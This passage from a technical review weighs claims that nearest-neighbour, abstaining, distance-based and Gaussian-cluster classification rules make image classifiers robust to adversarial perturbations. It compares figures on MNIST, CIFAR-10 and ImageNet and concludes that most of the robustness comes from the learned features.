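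Rejecting every image with a credibility score below 0.1 caught some of these adversarial images, but 28 per cent of those at the 0.2 limit still passed, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 91.15 per cent. The attack was not designed to raise credibility. When Sitawarin and Wagner required adversarial images to have high credibility in 2020, the mean length of the perturbations rose from 1.75 to 4.03 if every neighbour had to support the wrong label. The longer changes were plainly visible and resembled the wrong digit. Sitawarin and Wagner considered the score a potentially good filter for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, but warned that a better attack might show otherwise.

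The 2020 experiments also help separate the effect of the rule from that of the features. The table gives the mean length of the perturbations found for 100 correctly labelled MNIST images per classifier.

| Final decision | Ordinarily trained network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own final layer | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Neighbours at every layer | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Neighbours at the last convolutional layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |
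| Neighbours in pooled and compressed features | 1.26 | 2.40 |

Adversarial training doubled the length for the network's own final layer. Switching to a nearest-neighbour rule increased the length by less than 0.4 for the ordinary network and reduced it by about 0.4 to 0.5 for the adversarially trained one. Most of the robustness therefore came from the features. Even k-NN on raw pixels, with a length of 2.19, was more robust than every rule on ordinary features. The nearest-neighbour rule recovered some accuracy on unaltered images. With neighbours from the last convolutional layer, the adversarially trained network labelled 98.7 per cent of them correctly, compared with 96.5 per cent with its own final layer.

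Even the small gain on ordinary features is uncertain, because the figures are upper bounds from two different attacks. For neighbours at the last convolutional layer, the 2019 attack gave a mean of 2.10, which looked like a large improvement on 1.40, but the 2020 attack reduced it to 1.52. On pixels with k = 1, the 2020 attack still overestimated the exact value by 11 per cent, and an overestimate of the same size here would remove the remaining gain.

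CIFAR-10 provides the best evidence that the rule can help. Sitawarin and Wagner tested k-NN as a defence on a 20-layer residual network. Replacing the final layer with k-NN reduced the mean perturbation from 0.21 to 0.14 on ordinary features. On adversarially trained features, it raised the mean from 1.24 to 2.30, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 80.5 to 79.5 per cent. These results come from the weaker attack. On MNIST, the stronger attack lowered the corresponding mean for adversarially trained features by 22 per cent, but a 46 per cent reduction would be needed to cancel the gain on CIFAR-10. Some of the gain may therefore be real, but it depends on features that were already robust.

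### Declining to answer

If L is very large, the inequality guarantees almost nothing, however far apart the classes are in feature space. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a classifier could still be robust if it sometimes answered "don't know". In the paper's model, the attacker can move the features any distance, but only within a randomly chosen subspace.

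They first proved that if a classifier never abstains, then for at least one class, and for nearly every input in it, a random direction leads to a wrong label with probability close to one half or higher. This holds however far apart the classes are and whatever the shape of the decision boundary. The argument uses a ball around the origin so large that moving its centre to any typical input barely changes which points it contains. With two or more labels, at least one label fills no more than half of the ball. If an input has that label, a random point in the ball centred on it therefore has about an even chance, or better, of having a different label.

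Their remedy is a 1-NN rule with a threshold τ. It returns the nearest training point's label if that point is within τ and otherwise abstains. The attacker now has to bring the features within τ of a wrong-class training point. If there are p features, n training points and an s-dimensional subspace, and the nearest wrong-class point is r away, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

n · (cτ / (r√(1 − s/p)))^(p − s),

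where c is a constant and τ must be small compared with r√(1 − s/p). In many dimensions a random direction almost never points at a small target. For example, with 128 features, 50,000 training points and a single random line, the chance of passing within τ of any wrong-class point is below 10^−33 if all of them are at least 2τ away. This figure comes from the area of a cap on a sphere, so it does not depend on c.

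The gain comes from the rule, since the features can be arbitrarily sensitive, but it also requires that the attacker cannot choose a direction. The attacks on deep k-nearest neighbours chose one that brought the features close to those of training images with the wrong label. Balcan and colleagues suggest that their model may also describe changes such as brightness or rotation, which fit it better than a pixel attack designed for the network does. The theorem counts "don't know" as a success, so an attacker can still prevent a correct answer. A small τ also makes the rule abstain on more unaltered inputs.

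### A distance-based final layer

A network normally ends in a linear layer, which gives class i the score z·wᵢ + bᵢ for features z. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces this layer with a rule that compares the distances from z to the class centres, one per class. This amounts to 1-NN with one stored point per class.

Wang argues that a small change in the features alters inner products by a larger fraction than it alters distances. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the features make an average angle of 67 degrees with the weights of their own class and 90 degrees with those of other classes, so the inner products are small compared with the lengths of the vectors. Wang concludes that distances are more robust but also less able to tell similar classes apart.

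However, the prediction depends on which score is highest, not on the fraction by which each one changes. Since

‖z − cᵢ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·cᵢ + ‖cᵢ‖²,

and the first term is the same for every class, the nearest centre is the one with the largest value of z·cᵢ − ‖cᵢ‖²/2. That is a linear layer with weights cᵢ and constants −‖cᵢ‖²/2. On fixed features, a plain distance rule therefore cannot draw any boundary that a linear layer could not also draw.

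Wang's full method mixes fixed centres, computed from the training data, with temporary centres, computed from the batch of images being classified. The temporary centres rely on the labels that the original linear layer predicts for those images. The prediction for one image can therefore depend on the others in its batch. Wang added this stage to networks that were already adversarially trained, and trained only the new stage. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 74.1 to 76.4 per cent for the strongest network and from 58.0 to 63.6 per cent for the weakest. Across all the networks, including those for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 5.6 points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1 to 2.5 points.

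For one ImageNet network, Wang also tested parts of the method separately, with changes of up to 4/255.

| Final stage | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear layer | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Plain distance rule | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Mixed centres, inner products | 73.1% | 55.3% |
| Mixed centres, distances | 78.0% | 60.6% |

The 2.3-point gain comes from the final stage, because the features are the same throughout. It requires both the mixed centres and the distances, and the plain distance rule does worse than the layer it replaces. The adversarially trained network already provided the other 58 points before the change.

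Even 2.3 points could be partly because the new stage is hard to attack. Its temporary centres jump when a predicted label changes, so gradients give misleading directions. Wang found that this made a version with only temporary centres look robust when it was not. To reduce the problem, Wang attacked two smoother substitutes for the final method, added an attack that needs no gradients, and reported the lowest accuracy. An attack designed for the jumps might lower it further.

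### Certificates from clusters of features

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, bring the cluster model into feature space. They start from FARE-4, a version of the image encoder CLIP with additional adversarial training, and train new layers on top so that each class forms a roughly round Gaussian cluster in 128 dimensions. They then estimate each cluster's mean μᵢ, covariance matrix Σᵢ and share of the data πᵢ, and choose the class with the highest score

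−(z − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(z − μᵢ) − ln det Σᵢ + 2 ln πᵢ.

The first term is the squared distance to the cluster's centre, weighted more heavily in directions where the cluster is narrow. The other two terms adjust for the cluster's size and how common the class is.

If m is the gap between the two highest scores, the prediction withstands every feature change up to

R = m / (√(c² + λm) + c).

The constant c is half the steepest slope of the difference between the winning score and any other. λ is zero unless another class's cluster is wider than the predicted class's cluster in some direction. If the two classes are equally common and their clusters are round and equal in size, R is exactly the distance from z to the bisector between the two centres, as for a 1-NN rule that stores the centres. Dividing R by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image gives the radius in input space.

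On CIFAR-10, the method labels 90.1 per cent of unaltered images correctly. It certifies 78.2 per cent of images against changes of ℓ2 length 0.5 and 40.5 per cent against changes of length 1, compared with 60.2 and 39.5 per cent for the best earlier methods tested against it. On ImageNet, it certifies 45.7 per cent at length 1. A method that first cleans images with a diffusion model certifies 67.0 per cent, but it takes 36 minutes per image, compared with under three minutes for this method.

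These results treat the learned features as Gaussian, which is only roughly true. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the features' distribution and the fitted clusters is at most ε, certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower than the fitted clusters would give. An ε of 0.02 therefore lowers it by up to 10 percentage points. Small mismatches add up across independent features, so 0.01 in each of 128 features could lower it by 80 points. The formula for R holds at any point in feature space, whatever the distribution, so one can avoid relying on this bound by counting how many test images the formula certifies.

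The Lipschitz constant is the less reliable part of the certificate. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate it with CLEVER, a statistical method that extrapolates from gradients at sampled points near the image. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large. For instance, with R = 5 and an estimate of 5, an image receives a radius of 1, but if the true constant is 10, the formula supports only 0.5. The published percentages are therefore estimates of certified accuracy, and comparing them with methods that do not need this constant favours the new method.

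The rule converts the separation between clusters into a radius, but that separation and the low L come from the encoder and its extra training. The benchmark results don't include a test of the same rule on ordinary CLIP features, so they give no reason to credit the rule with the improvement.

### Learned metrics

One can keep the input variables and learn how much each counts in the distance, instead of training a network. A learned metric that is the same everywhere has the form ‖A(x − z)‖ for some matrix A, and 1-NN with this metric is equivalent to ordinary 1-NN on the linear features Ax. The Lipschitz constant L of this feature map is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector.

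Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, lets the metric vary from place to place, because a variable that separates the classes in one region may be useless in another. The 1-NN prediction stays the same as long as

2κ‖δ‖ < distance to the nearest point of another class − distance to the nearest point of the predicted class,

with both distances in the learned metric. This is the feature-radius inequality with κ in place of L. κ has one part for how far the metric stretches distances and another for how quickly the metric itself changes as the input moves.

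The second part makes the guarantee very weak. With the parameter limits in Touza's experiments, the formula gives a κ above 1,200 on any data set, so a lead of 10 in the learned metric would guarantee a radius of only about 0.004. This calculation assumes the worst metric that the limits allow, and the learned metric may vary much more slowly.

The experiments do not test adversarial perturbations. Across 13 data sets, the local metric was 7.0 points more accurate than Euclidean distance on one and 4.6 points on another, but its average rank was no better than that of global metrics. When test inputs contain random noise, Touza recommends a single set of weights for the whole input space. Because the nearest-neighbour rule stays the same, any gain from a learned metric comes from the features. So far, the evidence for such a gain concerns accuracy rather than robustness.
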